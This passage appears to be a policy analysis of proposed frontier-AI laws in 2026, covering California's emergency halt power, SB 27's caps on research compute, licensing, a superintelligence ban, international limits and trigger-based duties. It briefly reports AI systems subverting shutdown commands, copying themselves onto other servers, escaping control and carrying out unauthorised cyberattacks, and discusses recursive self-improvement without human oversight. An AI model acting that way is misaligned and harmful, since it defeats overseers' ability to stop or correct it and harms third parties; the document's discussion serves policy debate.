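California has already enacted a milder form of outside checking, a law on "independent verification organizations" that the state Assembly passed by 67 votes to 6 in August (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). A state agency has until January 2028 to take the required steps towards selecting and regulating these organisations, according to CalMatters' bill summary.

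The usual objection to outside evaluators is that they may not stay independent. Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Under AB 1, the state would choose the evaluator, so a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The developer might still win over someone who worked in its offices for years, so the state would probably need to rotate evaluators. Lorica also doubts that governments can hire enough people who understand these systems. But he likes the idea of giving outsiders access to internal models, and points out that Anthropic already gives METR researchers access much like an employee's.

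### A power to halt a model

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could use an emergency order under AB 1 to suspend a model's training, use or release. The office could also order a company to disclose information about an incident. British ministers have no such power.

The damage a mistaken order does depends on what the state suspends. Stopping a training run for two weeks would harm only the company, which would lose time and money. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use may cause an emergency of its own, especially if hospitals and businesses rely on it. It makes sense to require less evidence for stopping a training run than for withdrawing a model in use, and to make both kinds of order expire unless the state renews them.

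An order is also useless if nobody can carry it out, as with an open-weight model or an agent that has copied itself to other people's servers. Microsoft therefore wants high-consequence systems to have a "safety brake" that somebody outside the system has tested and can use to pause, isolate or shut it down. State senators introduced a further package of bills on 7 December that would require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

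Congress could block much of this, because the draft Great American AI Act might preempt some of California's testing and control requirements.

### Limits on compute for AI research

SB 27 is meant to slow research itself. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

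- A cap on the share of its computing power that a developer may use for frontier research. This includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
- A waiting period after a developer last changes a new model's parameters. The developer may go on training and testing the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to speed up its own frontier research.

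The bill leaves both numbers blank. Its effect depends almost entirely on how the legislature fills them in.

Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and a cap limits that share to 40 percent. Its researchers immediately lose a third of their computing power. But if the company's total grows fourfold a year, they regain the lost amount in about three and a half months, and they stay that far behind where they would have been without the cap. A full year's delay would require a cap of 15 percent.

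The waiting period matters more the faster AI improves. If it lasts six months and models become twice as useful for research every year, the company's researchers have to work with a model about 70 percent as useful as its newest. If models become twice as useful every month, the researchers' model is only a sixty-fourth as useful. A waiting period would therefore slow companies fairly little today and a great deal during recursive self-improvement, which is when the critics most want development to slow down.

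Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think the bill could gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They also worry that it may come too late, since their median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. Even the April start is doubtful, because a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

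Their biggest concern is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think a new small model can probably already beat a larger one that is several months old. For a new model trained with 10^25 operations to match a six-month-old model trained with 10^26, efficiency would have to improve tenfold in six months, or a hundredfold in a year. Even MIRI's weighted average, which is far above most estimates, is only 60-fold a year. The loophole is more serious if small models can learn from large models' answers, and it would be easier to close now than later.

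Enforcement would also start slowly. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, but these would not require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them, and each developer could choose its own way of counting operations. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could set other limits on the pace of progress, or a minimum share of computing power for safety. This is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, in which the regulator adjusts the limit as it learns. For the first 15 months, however, this regulator would learn mainly from reports that did not require independent verification.

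A limit on AI research has to define what counts as AI research. Lorica asks whether it would be recursive self-improvement if a company used a coding agent to improve its training software, or if the agent ran experiments and picked the best results. Without a clear answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Microsoft defines dangerous recursive self-improvement as AI that drives "successive rounds" of building more capable systems without meaningful human oversight. The coding agent wouldn't meet that definition if engineers checked its work, but a court would still have to decide how much checking is meaningful.

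SB 27 limits the resources that go into frontier research, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether AI is improving itself. Companies would still argue about which computing counts as research, but accountants settle similar disputes about tax relief for research and development. The bill's definition is good enough to start with, but a flat ban on recursive self-improvement would need a much better one.

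### Licences

A licence requires permission in advance. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems, once its pause ended. The Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, proposed by a group of senators in the previous Congress, would have created a new office within the Department of Commerce, but it lapsed. Bengio would require approval before training as well as before deployment.

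A licence to train is harder to design, because nobody can show that a model is safe before it exists. The developer could only show that it had good security, planned to test the model during training, and would stop if the tests gave certain results. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, so they let a company run a small trial first and use the results to decide whether it may run a larger one. An AI developer could similarly get permission to train a model up to a certain point, test it, and apply again to continue. This would be slow, and a model might gain a dangerous ability between two tests, but the authority would see evidence about the model itself long before release.

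Licensing tends to favour large companies. A $20 million application would take a fifth of the annual budget of a laboratory that spent $100 million a year, but only 0.2 percent for one that spent $10 billion. Mowshowitz rejects this objection to the California bills because their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for SB 27, which does not cover companies with smaller research budgets, but a weaker one for a licence that every developer of a frontier model would need. A government could exempt small laboratories, but some of them will eventually be able to train models as dangerous as today's best.

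### A pause and a ban

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new federal department was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no end date, so a slow or badly funded department could prolong the pause for years. Late rules would also extend it, whereas the EU postponed companies' duties when the technical standards were late. That would at least give companies a strong reason to help finish the rules.

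A pause on development would leave most of today's models in use, but people would go without the improvements that development would have brought. If AI's benefits grow by 20 percent a year, a one-year pause would leave them about a sixth lower each year than they would have been, for as long as that growth continued. The loss could be large if AI was about to speed up medical research. Supporters can reply that the benefits would still come later, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent, but a later cure would not help patients who died during the pause.

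Critics of a pause also say that development would move abroad, above all to China. Sanders answers that the United States and China would have to negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Some company leaders say they would cooperate, though nobody has yet offered to act first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition.

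The form of the pause affects how easily companies could evade it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) targets data centres. Inspectors can see a building site far more easily than a research programme, but companies could keep using existing data centres or build new ones abroad. Another of California's new bills, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. A single state would find that even harder to enforce, because a company could move its research to Texas without leaving the country.

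The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The best models might already meet this part of the definition, since they have proved famous mathematical conjectures and forecast events about as well as professionals. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is what people fear.

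The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' examples of dangerous capabilities include subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors may intend the ban to cover these systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped control and hacked other companies, and the sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of such capabilities.

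But people who face 20 years in prison need to know in advance what is illegal, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A law that punished only those who kept or used a model after discovering that it had a prohibited trait would be fairer and would give developers less reason to avoid looking for it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

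A mistaken ban could be hard to undo. In the 1970s, NIH relaxed its rules on genetic engineering because scientists could study the danger in sealed laboratories. If a ban on building superintelligence covers even laboratory work, it will be much harder to find out that the ban was unnecessary. Supporters can reply that Congress can repeal a ban, while a superintelligence might be impossible to get rid of. This is the argument from option value again, and on this point it favours the critics of light rules. But it justifies a long pause just as well as a permanent ban, and a pause that Congress had to renew every few years would make legislators look at the evidence.

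### An international agreement

National limits would work better if rival countries adopted them too. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the requirements for a global limit on training to a tax system. Governments would first write the rules, like a tax code. They would then prevent most violations at the source, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Afterwards, inspectors would check the records, as tax auditors do.

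For AI, the first step would be to limit the size of training runs. To prevent violations, governments could license the sale of chips, check who buys them, or require chips that stop working unless the authorities renew their licence. Inspectors could compare a registry of chips with each data centre's records. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware isn't ready, and they don't assume that governments have the political will.

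The main objection is that a country could cheat in secret, and cheating would get easier as dangerous models came to need fewer chips. Negotiators would also have to agree on what happens to a country that refuses to join. Export controls on chips would hurt most countries, but a country that could make its own advanced chips might ignore them.

### Strict duties that wait for a trigger

A government could require reports and tests now, and at the same time enact stricter duties that take effect only if a trigger is met. This kind of contingent law would be an alternative to both light rules and a licence for every model.

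Microsoft's white paper proposes something similar. Government testing of the most advanced models would become mandatory before release. Legislation would also authorize officials in advance to impose further measures, starting with demands for information, more testing and conditions on deployment. If those weren't enough, officials could restrict a developer's access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. The paper is vaguer about its most ambitious idea, legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. One heading calls for such limits, but the summary proposes only a "conversation" about whether to put those capabilities off limits.

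A fuller version might look like this:

1. From the first day, developers report incidents and how they use computing power, and government experts can test any frontier model, including those that companies use only internally.
2. The law also contains a licensing system and a cap on research computing, with the numbers filled in, but neither applies yet.
3. They start if a model crosses a set capability threshold or causes a serious incident. A forecast of disaster could start an inspection.
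4. They also start on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes evidence that they aren't needed, so an official can't prevent them by doing nothing.

The regulator would have to hire people and practise before anything happened, because Winter and Bullock expect preparation to take years.

A design like this could save a lot of time. Suppose a harm builds up evenly over three years. If the legislature needs two years to respond, two-thirds of the harm occurs before the rules take effect (q = 0.67), far above the limit of 0.20 in the two-period example. If the strict duties are already law and take three months to start, q is only 0.08. But this assumes that the trigger works. If the full harm occurs whenever the trigger misses a danger, average q stays below 0.20 only if the trigger misses no more than about 13 percent of dangers. No trigger has a record close to good enough to show that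 it would miss so few.

People who prefer light rules would still dislike the uncertainty. A company would have to plan for a licensing system that might start next month or never, and investors might act as if it had already started. A false alarm could halt useful work, and officials who had built a large regulator would have a reason to use it. Some would also object to the fixed date, since it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the rules light.

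Critics of light rules would object to waiting for a trigger, because until it was met, companies could keep building more capable models without showing that they were safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no useful warning before the disaster, so on their view the duties would stay dormant until it was too late. Critics would also fear a repeal just before the duties applied, which is a risk with any contingent law.
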